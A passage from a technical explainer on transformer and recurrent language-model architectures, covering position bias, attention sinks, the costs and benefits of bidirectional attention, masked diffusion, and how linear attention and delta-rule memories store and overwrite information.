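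The comparison with the trained model is harder to interpret. Before training, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one, and after training about 1,000 times. Training also spread the peak at the end over the last 10–15% of the tokens, and added sharp spikes where the test text switched from one document to another. Chowdhury concludes that standard training doesn't overcome the architecture's initial bias. However, recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next word, so the model may have learned much of its preference for them from its data. The tenfold increase in the ratio between the most and least influential positions suggests that training strengthened the bias rather than just leaving it in place.

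Wu and colleagues trained small networks, which retrieved information best from both ends of the input only when the training examples had placed the answers at both ends. Training on examples with no positional bias, or with a bias towards a single position, didn't produce this U-shaped pattern.

### From influence to accuracy

Influence here means the average effect of small changes over many texts, and Chowdhury says it doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy. A token with little average influence can still determine an answer if it receives a large attention weight. If one token among 2,000 has a scaled attention score of 10 and all the others have 0, the softmax gives that token 92% of the weight, regardless of its position. Trained attention can thus override the uniform starting point when the question makes clear what to look for.

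The U shape first attracted attention as a finding about accuracy. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues asked models questions about a set of documents and varied the position of the relevant one. According to Chowdhury's summary, GPT-3.5 and Claude did best when the relevant document was near the beginning or end. Results for newer models are much less uniform. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash found simple facts with high accuracy at every position, even when the document was nearly as long as the model's input limit. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every position, but ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to about 80% at the exact midpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest U shape, and its accuracy on questions requiring inference dropped to nearly 50% in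 the middle.

*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested questions about code with the relevant code at the start, middle or end of the prompt. Most models did best when it was at the end, particularly for the older programming language COBOL. Llama-3.1-405B answered only 40% of open-ended questions correctly when given 128,000 tokens of COBOL with the relevant code at the start. If the first tokens had a general advantage, the models should have done best with the relevant code there.

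The most informative tests vary the surrounding text as well as the position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a prompt of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. They filled the rest with other problems and their worked solutions, with problems that had no solutions, or with unrelated prose. They didn't test the start, so their results can't confirm or rule out a full U shape. With worked solutions and about 64,000 tokens, accuracy on 50 problems was:

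| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% | 0% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% |

GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, all released by May 2026, show almost no weakness in the middle on this test. But when Zhang and colleagues left out the solutions, the four newest models lost between 16 and 56 percentage points in the middle, depending on the model and the length. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points in the middle among worked solutions, but with unrelated prose it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. Its mask, depth and position encodings were the same in both tests, so the architecture alone can't explain the loss. Qwen 2.5-7B was an exception,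 losing 30 points in the middle of 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose.

Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end, which suggests that the models had often solved the wrong problem. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, all nine models came within 4 points of their usual accuracy on problems placed there. The copy made the target more recent and more prominent, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of position. The researchers accept that, when the surrounding questions were unanswered, they may have measured confusion between similar questions more than a weakness of the middle itself.

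Developers rarely publish the results needed to determine how their newest models behave. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context tests in the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and found none of them.

### Over-squashing

Over-squashing concerns how much information about all of a text's tokens can fit into one vector of fixed size, whereas position bias concerns how the tokens divide up the influence on the output. The final position of a causal model has to predict the next token from a single hidden state, however long the text is. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2024 result by Barbero and colleagues about two texts that differ only in their last token. As the shared part gets longer, the final hidden states of the two texts can become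 arbitrarily similar, until the model can barely distinguish them.

For example, when attention is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, replacing one token changes the average by only a thousandth of the difference between the old and new vectors. Sharper attention reduces this loss, and the residual connection lets the last token's own vector bypass the averaging. Long texts therefore risk this loss, especially where attention is spread widely, but the result doesn't imply that every long prompt suffers from it. Lee also connects the problem to the number of routes to the output, since early tokens can reach it through many later positions, while the last token can reach it only through its own.

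### Attention sinks

In many trained transformers, later positions give a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it is irrelevant to the meaning of the text. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023. Their explanation, which Lee reviews, is that softmax weights have to sum to one, so attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available. Models develop weaker sinks when researchers replace the softmax with a function that allows weights of zero, which supports this explanation.

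Wu and colleagues use the mask to explain where the sinks form. The first token's information can reach every position, directly or through other positions, so they call it a center node. Their theory fits two observations by Gu and colleagues. When each position can read only a limited number of recent tokens, the sink stays on the first token of the whole text rather than moving to the first token in view. Under a prefix mask, all the prefix tokens become sinks.

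Chowdhury argues that the geometry of the causal mask forces attention sinks to exist before training makes use of them. This confuses a token's influence on the output with the attention it receives within one layer. If each position attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, position 1,000 gives the first token a thousandth of its attention, the same as every other token. The first token gains influence because its information travels through many positions over several layers. A sink is a token that receives a large attention weight within one layer, which requires attention scores that differ between tokens, and training has to produce those differences.

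A sink may have little influence on the output. Gu and colleagues found that sink tokens tend to have small value vectors, so a position can give them much of its attention without taking in much content. Removing the sinks still made models worse. Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sinks are useful because attention to a token with little content slows the mixing of information among the other tokens. This is compatible with the softmax explanation, since a model that has to put attention somewhere harmless also benefits from less mixing. The mask then helps explain why the sink is usually the first token.

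### Bidirectional attention has no built-in favourite

Without a mask, uniform attention over four tokens gives each token a weight of 1/4 after any number of layers. With residual connections weighted at one half, after two layers each position has a weight of 0.44 on its own token and 0.19 on each of the other three. The architecture therefore gives extra weight to a position's own token, but not to the beginning or end of the text.

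Training can still create a preference for certain positions. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks to label a ninth item from eight labelled ones, using examples where the matching item was always first or last, and then tested them on the same task. Without position encodings, a causal network learned to favour the first item but not the last. An unmasked network without encodings had no comparable preference for the first item because it had no information about the items' order. With encodings, networks learned to favour both ends, with or without the mask. The test was small and synthetic, but it shows that removing the causal mask removes one source of position bias, while the data and position encodings remain sources.

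### Recurrence: fading memories and lasting ones

A recurrent layer has only one route from an early token to the end of the text, through every update in between. In models such as Mamba, each number in the memory follows a rule of the form

$$s_t = a_t\, s_{t-1} + b_t\, x_t$$

where the gate $a_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains. The contribution of token $j$ to the memory at a later position $t$ is

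$$\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} a_k\right) b_j\, x_j$$

If every gate is 0.99, about 0.004% of a token's contribution remains after 1,000 updates. If every gate is 0.999, about 37% remains. A recurrent layer therefore gives recent tokens more weight by default, but a small change in the gates can greatly change how much of an earlier token remains. Mamba computes its gates from the input, so how much it retains depends on the input too. Separately, the memory's fixed size affects whether it has room for everything worth keeping.

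*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh et al., 2025) found that a model can recall the beginning of a text well even though the influence of earlier tokens fades. Falcon Mamba 7B was given lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked for the object of one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements near the beginning and end of the list. It dropped further in the middle when all the statements used the same verb, so recall depended on content as well as position.

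To find out how the model retains early statements, Airlangga and colleagues multiplied the gates over the whole list and identified parts of the memory where most of the products were at least 0.7. These parts were concentrated in a few layers. Setting their gates to zero while the model read the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, whereas doing the same to randomly chosen parts had little effect. Starting one layer's memory with random numbers instead of zeros mainly improved recall of statements in the middle of the list, which suggests that the first statements benefit from entering an empty memory. Random tokens between the list and the question lowered accuracy at every position, but they affected recent statements most and so reduced their advantage.

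A U shape in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model uses attention or recurrence. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry et al., 2025) compared four transformers with three recurrent models, one of which (RecurrentGemma) also has attention layers. Each prompt repeated one token many times among random tokens and ended with that token. All seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed it earlier. The extra probability was largest for the most recent of these in Mistral and for the earliest in Falcon Mamba. In Gemma, the peak moved from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions grew. No pattern consistently separated the transformers from the recurrent models.

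In a harder test, Bajaj and colleagues asked the models to recall one of five short token sequences, with 200 random tokens between neighbouring sequences. The transformers and RecurrentGemma mostly gave the highest probability to the correct continuation. Mamba and Falcon Mamba were less reliable, particularly for sequences near the end of the prompt. If their memory simply faded with distance, they would have recalled those sequences best.

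## Bidirectional attention: what access to the whole text adds and costs

With bidirectional attention, a model can use later words to work out an earlier word's meaning at that word's own position. In "The bass swam away", the first layer at "bass" can take in "swam", and from the second layer on, every position that attends to "bass" can receive the fish meaning. But no state is final until the text is complete, so generating text takes a lot of computation.

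### How later words change earlier states

Suppose a bidirectional model receives the sentence one word at a time, and "bass" has the same scaled scores against the four words as before: 0, 1, 2 and 0. Its attention weights in the first layer are then:

| Text so far | The | bass | swam | away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bass | 27% | 73% | | |
| The bass swam | 9% | 24% | 67% | |
| The bass swam away | 8% | 22% | 61% | 8% |

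Adding "swam" changes the state at "bass" in a useful way. "Away" adds little information about the bass, but it takes 8% of the attention weight, so it changes the state too. The same happens at every other position, and the changes carry into the higher layers. Only the first layer's keys and values stay the same, because they depend only on the token and its position number. Every higher layer computes its keys and values from states that have changed.

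Bidirectional attention lets the model revise a misreading at the tokens where it began. In "The old man the boat", the columns above "old" and "man" can use "the boat" to represent a noun and a verb. But if this revision happens at layer 10, a position that attends to "man" at layer 5 still gets the unrevised version, so the timing problem that Lepori and colleagues found with "bank" remains even without the causal mask.

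### The cost of writing 1,000 tokens

Let one position update mean computing one position's column of hidden states, from the first layer to the last. A causal model that writes 1,000 tokens makes one update per token and takes everything else from the KV cache. A bidirectional model that writes one token at a time has to update the whole text at each step, which comes to

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + 1000 = \frac{1000 \cdot 1001}{2} = 500{,}500$$

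The number of attention comparisons grows even faster, because each updated position compares its query with every key. The bidirectional model makes about 334 million comparisons per head and layer, while the causal model makes 500,500. A long prompt also widens the gap in updates. With a 10,000-token prompt, the causal model makes 11,000 updates and the bidirectional model makes 10.5 million.

The bidirectional model does save some memory. Ewer and colleagues point out that a causal model has to keep every layer's keys and values, while a model that recomputes everything can discard each layer's states once it has computed the next layer's. These differences don't matter for classification or search, where one pass is enough under either mask.

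### How masked diffusion models reduce the cost

A masked diffusion model makes repeated passes over the text but fills several placeholders in each pass. Starting with 1,000 placeholders and filling ten at a time takes 100 passes over 1,000 positions, or 100,000 updates. Filling one at a time would take a million updates, twice as many as the bidirectional model that adds tokens at the end needs, because the diffusion model also processes the unfilled placeholders.

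A model that fills several blanks at once can produce mismatched words, because it predicts each blank separately. Suppose two neighbouring blanks could equally well be "swam away" or "sounded flat". Each of the four words then has a probability of 50% in its place, so a model that draws both words in the same pass writes "swam flat" or "sounded away" half the time. If it fills in "swam" first, the next pass can make "away" nearly certain. Using fewer passes therefore takes less compute but produces more mismatches, which is one reason to fill in the most confident predictions first.

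Block-wise generation cuts the work again. The model finishes one block of text before it starts the next, and doesn't process the blocks that haven't begun. With blocks of 100 tokens, the counts are:

| Method for 1,000 tokens | Passes | Position updates |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, one token at a time, with a KV cache | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bidirectional, one token at a time | 1,000 | 500,500 |
| Masked diffusion over the whole text, ten tokens per pass | 100 | 100,000 |
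| The same in blocks, recomputing finished blocks | 100 | 55,000 |
| The same in blocks, storing finished blocks | 109 | 10,900 |

The last row includes one extra pass over each of the first nine blocks to compute the states of the finished text. Even the diffusion method with the fewest updates makes about eleven times as many as the causal model. But it makes them in 109 rounds instead of 1,000, and a graphics processor can update many positions in parallel, so it may still finish sooner.

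Storing finished blocks exactly requires a mask that stops them from attending to later ones. Attention is then bidirectional within a block and causal between blocks, so information in a later block cannot change a word in an earlier one.

Most masked diffusion models of 2025 and 2026 make some compromise of this kind. iLLaDA generates text block by block, and DiffusionGemma refines 256 tokens at a time. WeDLM keeps the causal mask, so its good benchmark results aren't evidence for bidirectional attention. As of late 2026, masked diffusion can generate general text, but these three models don't show that access to the text on both sides makes the output better.

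### Comparisons that change only the mask

The gain from bidirectional attention depends on which position supplies the answer. Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as detecting paraphrases and judging sentiment. Gemma 2 comes from causal pretraining, and they kept the causal mask in some runs and removed it in others. To get one vector for the whole text, they either took the state of the last token or averaged the states of all tokens. The average GLUE scores were:

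| Model and source of the vector | Causal | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, last token | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| 2B, average of all tokens | 84.5 | 89.4 |
| 9B, last token | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 9B, average of all tokens | 87.5 | 89.7 |

The last token has access to the whole text under either mask, and the choice of mask made a difference of only half a point when its state was used. The average also includes the early tokens, whose states under a causal mask reflect only the beginning of the text. Suganthan and colleagues describe the improvement from bidirectional attention as dramatic, but their figures support this only for methods that use the early tokens.

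Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*. They built encoder-decoders by copying Gemma 2's weights into both the encoder and the decoder, then continuing training on up to 2 trillion tokens. They split each training text in the middle, gave the first half to the encoder and trained the model to predict the second half. The version with 2 billion parameters in each part averaged 49.7 on a set of benchmarks after this training, and 46.4 on another set after instruction tuning. Keeping the encoder causal and changing nothing else lowered these scores by 4.1 and 4.7 points, to 45.6 and 41.7. The causal encoder did worse even though it had less to relearn, since the original weights came from causal training.

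The mask doesn't explain all of the encoder-decoder's advantage. After instruction tuning, the version with the causal encoder still scored 2.7 points more than the ordinary Gemma 2 2B, although it had scored lower before tuning. It also has twice as many parameters, but uses a similar amount of compute per text. Extra training explains only part of the difference, since training Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens raised its score on the first set of benchmarks to 48.6, below the bidirectional version's 49.7.

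Zhang and colleagues also kept the bidirectional encoder and changed the objective. With UL2, a mixture of tasks in which the model restores missing text, the score after instruction tuning was 42.4 instead of 46.4, a difference about as large as the one from the mask. But the objective may explain only part of this difference, because the better-scoring runs also learned from a larger model's predictions and the UL2 runs didn't. On SuperGLUE, a harder set of language-understanding tasks, UL2 scored higher, with 90.5 against 88.3.

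Ewer and colleagues changed the mask while keeping next-token prediction. They trained two six-layer models on web text in stretches of 128 tokens. On new text, the bidirectional model reached a perplexity of 104.6 and the causal one 110.5. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Letting each token attend to the whole prefix helped a little, even at next-token prediction. Both models were very weak by current standards, and nobody has run this test at a large scale because recomputation takes so much compute.

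### Comparisons that change the mask and the objective together

Weller and colleagues' paired Ettin models are larger and much better trained, with up to 2 trillion tokens each, but the encoders differ from the decoders in both attention mask and training objective. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Encoders also did better at retrieval, while decoders did better on average at the generative tasks, with large leads in completing everyday scenarios and recalling trivia.

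The encoders' results differed across the nominally generative tasks in these averages. Weller and colleagues had the encoders generate text by placing three placeholders at the end of the text and repeatedly filling in the first. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 and the same-sized decoder 33.6. So the encoders were weaker at producing text than at choosing between answers.

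They then converted finished models from one kind into the other with 50 billion tokens of further training. For the decoders they followed LLM2Vec, a method that switches on bidirectional attention and trains the model to predict a hidden token from the state at the position before it. The results depended on the task:

- On MNLI, converted decoders stayed at about the level of the original decoders.
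- In retrieval, conversion helped at every size, but at 400 million parameters the converted decoder reached 41.4 and the native encoder 42.2.
- In generation, encoders converted into decoders were level with native decoders at 68 million parameters and more than 6 points behind at 1 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger pair scored 18.9 and 32.0.

Fifty billion tokens are only about 2.5% of the original training, so these results show that a short conversion doesn't undo a long training, but they don't rule out conversion in general. Weller and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues that found the opposite. In that study, models that began with next-token prediction and then switched to masked-token prediction did best in nearly all cases. But it used only 100 billion tokens of pretraining, and Weller and colleagues suspect that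 next-token prediction has an advantage when training data is limited, because the model learns from every token of a text, while with masked-token prediction it learns only from the hidden ones.

### Why embeddings from decoders are strong

Search systems often compare texts by their sentence embeddings, which are single vectors arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Many strong embedding models started as decoders, even though causal attention leaves the early words without information from later text. Part of the explanation is that these models often no longer use causal attention. Every decoder tested in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, November 2026) switched to bidirectional attention before it learned to produce embeddings.

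To find the rest of the explanation, Okada and colleagues trained encoders and decoders from scratch on the same 10 or 20 billion tokens, depending on model size. They compared both with decoders of the same size that already had about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining. All the models then went through the same embedding training, and each embedding was the average over all positions. The mean scores over five kinds of task were:

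| Language and size | Encoder from scratch | Decoder from scratch | Pretrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5B | 62.1 | 57.1 | 62.8 |
| Japanese, 1B | 63.5 | 61.5 | 66.4 |
| English, 0.5B | 53.7 | 52.1 | 56.5 |
| English, 1B | 54.8 | 52.9 | 57.6 |

With equal data, the encoder did better in every comparison, so the strength of decoder-based embeddings comes mainly from their pretraining. The amount of text isn't the only factor, since InstructLM-500M, trained on about 100 billion tokens, gave embeddings about as good as those of Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on about 18 trillion. In Japanese retrieval, the small encoder still beat the pretrained decoder of its size, by 61.1 to 55.5.

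Here too, the attention mask, the pretraining objective and some details of the layers all varied together. Okada and colleagues believe the objective is the main cause of the encoder's lead, because masked-token prediction gives each token a representation based on both sides of the text. But a visible token has a two-sided representation only if the attention mask lets it attend in both directions, so their explanation supports the mask as the main cause at least as well. The encoder's lead over the English 0.5B decoder shrank during pretraining, from 2.1 points a quarter of the way through the first stage to 1.5 at the end. They didn't test whether it would disappear with more data.

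They also measured how quickly a pretrained decoder learns to use the newly visible text. In the English 1B model, 39% of a position's attention went to later tokens after 100 training steps, and 62% after 3,000. The correlation between the model's similarity scores and human judgements had already risen from 0.39 to 0.84 in the first 100 steps. Much of the early improvement therefore came before the model's attention had finished shifting towards later tokens.

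### A composition task that separates encoders from decoders

Benchmark scores depend on both what a model can compute and what it happened to learn. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) studied only what a model can compute. They proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that there is a task a shallow encoder can solve and a decoder of limited size can't.

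The task is to apply a chain of functions, each written out in the prompt as a table. The function that comes last in the chain stands first in the prompt, and a query at the very end determines which entries count. With $L$ functions $z_1, \ldots, z_L$, a starting value $z_0$ and a query $w$, the model has to compute

$$i_0 = z_0, \qquad i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell)$$

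and output $i_L$. A small case with two functions looks like this:

| Order in the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Second function | (red, 1) → 4, (red, 2) → 1, (blue, 1) → 2, (blue, 2) → 3 |
| 2. First function | 1 → 2, 2 → 1 |
| 3. Starting value | 1 |
| 4. Query | blue |

The first function turns 1 into 2, and the second turns (blue, 2) into 3, so the answer is 3. A decoder can find it at the last position by looking up the starting value in layer 1, the entry 1 → 2 in layer 2, and (blue, 2) → 3 in layer 3. In general this takes $L+1$ layers, and the model can be narrow.

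Two layers would be enough in this small case. The entry 1 → 2 comes after the second function's table, so in the first layer it can look up both (red, 2) and (blue, 2) and store the results, 1 and 3. The last position then needs only that entry and the colour. But with a million colours, the entry would have to store a million results in one hidden state, because it can't attend to the query that follows it.

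Chen and colleagues proved that no other shortcut works either once the tables and the number of possible queries are large enough. They treat each function's tokens as one participant in a conversation with $L$ rounds, one per layer. Later participants can ask earlier ones for information, but the replies have a limited length, and the earlier participants keep no record of the questions. The proof constructs, layer by layer, a large set of tables for the last-applied function that all produce the same replies. After $L$ rounds, the final position can't distinguish these tables, although some require different answers.

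An encoder avoids the problem because its first layer can bring the query to every position, so every table entry in the example has access to "blue". In the next layer, the entry 1 → 2 can look up (blue, 2) and become 1 → 3, a shortcut across both functions. In longer chains, each further layer can join two shortcuts into one twice as long, so the encoder needs at most $2\log_2 L + 1$ layers for $L$ functions. For 64 functions, it needs at most 13 layers, while the decoder's method of one lookup per layer takes 65.

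The theorem concerns how requirements grow with very long inputs, and it doesn't rule out any model of practical size. It applies when

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the size of each head, $p$ the number of bits per value and $n$ the length of the prompt. A model with vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits has $Hdp = 65{,}536$. Even if it had only two layers, the prompt would need at least $2^{4096}$ tokens before the theorem applied. The result also doesn't show that encoders have no comparable weakness. Chen and colleagues explain that a similar limit for encoders would settle long-open problems about the power of simple circuits, so the lack of one may only reflect how hard it is to prove.

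### Count3

Ewer and colleagues designed a task in which each new token makes earlier work obsolete. In Count3, a model reads $n$ whole numbers, counts the pairs $(i, j)$ for which

$$x_i + x_j + x_n \equiv 0 \pmod n$$

and outputs the remainder of that count after division by $n$. A number may pair with itself, and the order of a pair counts. For the sequence 3, 3, 1, 2, the length is 4 and the last number is 2, so the sum of a pair must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Four pairs give 3 + 3 and one gives 1 + 1. The count is 5 and the answer is 1.

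The model appends the 1 and continues. The length is now 5, the last number is 1, and the pairs must leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Nine pairs qualify, and the answer is 4. The remainders modulo 4 from the previous step are useless. A bidirectional model can bring the new length and last number to every position and recompute the remainders, and Ewer and colleagues proved that it can do this with a fixed number of layers. In a causal model, the earlier columns can't receive the new values.

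Ewer and colleagues' lower bound for causal models depends on a conjecture about Count3. Two simple algorithms solve the task. One tries all pairs, which takes about $n^2$ steps after the last number arrives, and the other builds a table of remainders, which takes about $n$ memory cells that are specific to this $n$. The conjecture is that every algorithm needs either that many steps or that much length-specific memory. A causal model of fixed width with $L$ layers does work proportional to $nL$ for the last token, so the first option requires $L$ to grow in proportion to $n$. The second requires a new table for each length. The old tables can't be overwritten, so they add up to about $n^2$ cells in a cache whose size is proportional to $nL$, and $L$ again has to grow with $n$.

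The experimental results match the prediction. Small models had to extend a sequence of 16 random numbers to 64. The bidirectional model learned the task almost perfectly, but the causal models failed, as did a model with a prefix mask over the first 16 numbers. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o also did poorly after fine-tuning, even with the algorithm's code in the prompt. Llama learned an easier version that counts single numbers instead of pairs, so the prompt format wasn't the obstacle.

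A second control let the model reuse earlier results by fixing the divisor at 128, using the first number in place of the last, and asking only whether a suitable pair exists. Both kinds of model got more than 99% of whole sequences right, so causal attention can handle relations among three numbers when earlier results stay valid. Ewer and colleagues say that no decoder of any size can learn Count3 efficiently, but their lemma doesn't support that for short sequences, because it only requires the number of layers to grow with the length. They also show that a decoder could solve the task by writing out a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the sequence.

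### A function that a decoder computes and an encoder cannot

Removing the mask also takes something away. Ewer and colleagues describe a two-layer decoder without position numbers that no encoder can match exactly, whatever its size. Each layer averages everything that a position can read and adds the result to the position's own vector. For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the outputs at the first and second position are

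$$4x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{7x_1 + 9x_2}{4}$$

With a third input, the decoder's last output also depends on the order of the first two. An encoder needs position information to match this. Suppose it adds 1 to the first input and 2 to the second. The inputs 2 and 1 then both become 3. Averaging two identical vectors gives the same vector, so the encoder's output for "2, 1" is the same as for "2" alone. The decoder's outputs for these two texts are 5.75 and 8.

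Any other set of added position vectors has the same weakness, as long as the inputs can be arbitrary real numbers. The proof requires exact equality on every possible input, so it doesn't rule out an encoder that comes very close. An actual language model has a finite vocabulary, so the problem would arise only if the difference between two of its token vectors exactly cancelled the difference between two position vectors.

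## Recurrence: reading through a memory of fixed size

A recurrent layer's fixed-size memory saves space, but the layer can't reread earlier text, so it can't recover anything an update erases. It also makes each update before it has read the text that follows.

### From the classical network to linear attention

A classical recurrent network updates its memory by

$$s_t = \tanh(W s_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

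where $W$ and $U$ are learned matrices and $\tanh$ squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Every token can change all the numbers at once, so it is hard to replace one item without disturbing the others. The LSTM, a design from 1997, added gates that control how much of each number to keep, write and read out. Both designs are slow to train on long texts, because the computer has to finish token 499 before it can start on token 500.

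Linear attention avoids this delay. Park, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *cuDNN Linear Attention*, a paper on faster software for recurrent layers, derive it by removing the softmax from ordinary attention. Without the softmax, $(QK^\top)V$ equals $Q(K^\top V)$, so a layer can combine the keys with the values first and bring in the queries later. Under a causal mask, the product of keys and values becomes a running sum:

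$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

Here $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are rows of numbers, and $k_t^\top v_t$ is a table of the products of each number in the key with each number in the value. The memory $S$ is a table of the same size, however long the text gets.

Suppose a model reads the text "A 4 B 3 C 6", and an earlier layer has already joined each letter to its digit. The keys for A, B and C are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the values are the digits themselves. After the text, the memory is a column containing 4, 3 and 6. The question "C?" produces the query (0, 0, 1), which picks out the 6.

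Training is fast because the old memory enters the update without a $\tanh$ around it, so a computer can merge many updates into one calculation. The software splits the text into chunks, processes all the tokens in a chunk together, and passes the memory from one chunk to the next.

### Forgetting and editing

Suppose the text continues with "A 9". Linear attention adds 9 to the 4 that it already holds for A, and a later question about A returns 13. There are two ways to deal with the old value. A layer can shrink its whole memory before it writes, or it can subtract what the memory currently holds for this particular key. For the extended text, lookups return:

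| Update at "A 9" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 13 | 3 | 6 |
| Decay that keeps half | 11 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Decay that keeps nothing | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta rule at full strength | 9 | 3 | 6 |

RetNet, one of the models whose updates *OSDN* (2026) lists side by side, decays its memory by the same factor at every token. Mamba computes the factor from the input. Its second version, Mamba-2, uses

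$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, k_t^\top v_t, \qquad \alpha_t = e^{A\Delta_t}$$

where $A$ is a learned negative number for each head. The gate $\Delta_t$ controls writing and forgetting together. With $A = -1$, a gate of 0.01 keeps 99% of the memory and writes almost nothing, while a gate of 3 writes strongly and keeps only 5%. A head with $A$ closer to zero can write strongly and forget less, but no head can clear the old value of A and leave B and C untouched. According to *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), the newer Mamba-3 has a more expressive way of writing but still doesn't subtract what is already stored.

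The delta rule does subtract it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t^\top \left(v_t - k_t S_{t-1}\right)$$

The term $k_t S_{t-1}$ is the old value that the memory returns for the new key, and the layer writes only the difference between the new value and the old one. The write strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this difference the layer writes. *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) identifies this update with the Widrow–Hoff learning rule, an old idea from machine learning. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) describes both the delta rule and linear attention as one step of training on the pair $(k, v)$. The delta rule reduces the squared error between the stored value and the right one, which is zero once the lookup is correct. Linear attention instead increases the match between them, which has no upper limit, so reading "A 4" twice stores an 8.

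Current models combine the two methods:

| Update | What it writes | What it erases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | The whole new value | Nothing |
| Mamba-2 | The new value, scaled by the gate | A share of everything in the head |
| DeltaNet | The difference from the stored value | The old value for the same key |
| Gated DeltaNet | The difference from the stored value | The old value for the key, and a share of everything |
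| Kimi Delta Attention | The difference from the stored value | The old value for the key, and a separate share of each row of the table |

In Park and colleagues' notation, Gated DeltaNet computes

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t^\top \left(v_t - \alpha_t k_t S_{t-1}\right)$$

and Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single decay $\alpha_t$ with one number per row. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2, the Qwen3.8 family uses Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, each alongside some layers of ordinary attention.

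The delta rule can change one stored value without changing the others only if the keys don't overlap. Suppose each key has two numbers, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.6, 0.8). After "A 4 B 3 C 6", linear attention returns 10.8 for C, because the query for C also picks up part of the values stored for A and B. The delta rule returns 6 for C, but writing C changes A from 4 to 4.72 and B from 3 to 3.96. Three keys can't be independent in two dimensions, so for some sets of values, no state of this memory returns all three correctly.

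### How much memory a layer needs

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compare how much a layer has to store after about 32,000 tokens, with 16 bits per number:

| Layer | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full multi-head attention, 32 heads | 512 MiB |
| Attention with keys and values shared between heads | 128 MiB |
| The same, limited to the latest 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet, 30 heads | 1.05 MiB |

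For every token, the full attention layer stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per head. The Gated DeltaNet layer stores 30 tables of 96 by 192 numbers, as much as full attention stores for 67 tokens. At about a million tokens, full attention would need 16 GiB, and the Gated DeltaNet layer would still need 1.05 MiB. Merrill and colleagues' own model saves less memory, because its Gated DeltaNet layers replaced attention that was already limited to 4,096 tokens.

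### Why recall needs memory that grows with the text

A counting argument sets a minimum on the memory a model needs for recall. In "A 4 B 3 C 6", each letter can have any of ten digits, so there are 1,000 possible texts of this form. Suppose a model has only 9 bits of memory when it reaches the question. Nine bits can take 512 different states, so at least two of the texts leave the memory in the same state. These two texts differ in at least one letter, and if the question is about that letter, the model gives the same answer for both texts and is wrong about one. With $N$ keys and $V$ possible values for each, a model that answers every question correctly needs at least

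$$N \log_2 V \text{ bits}$$

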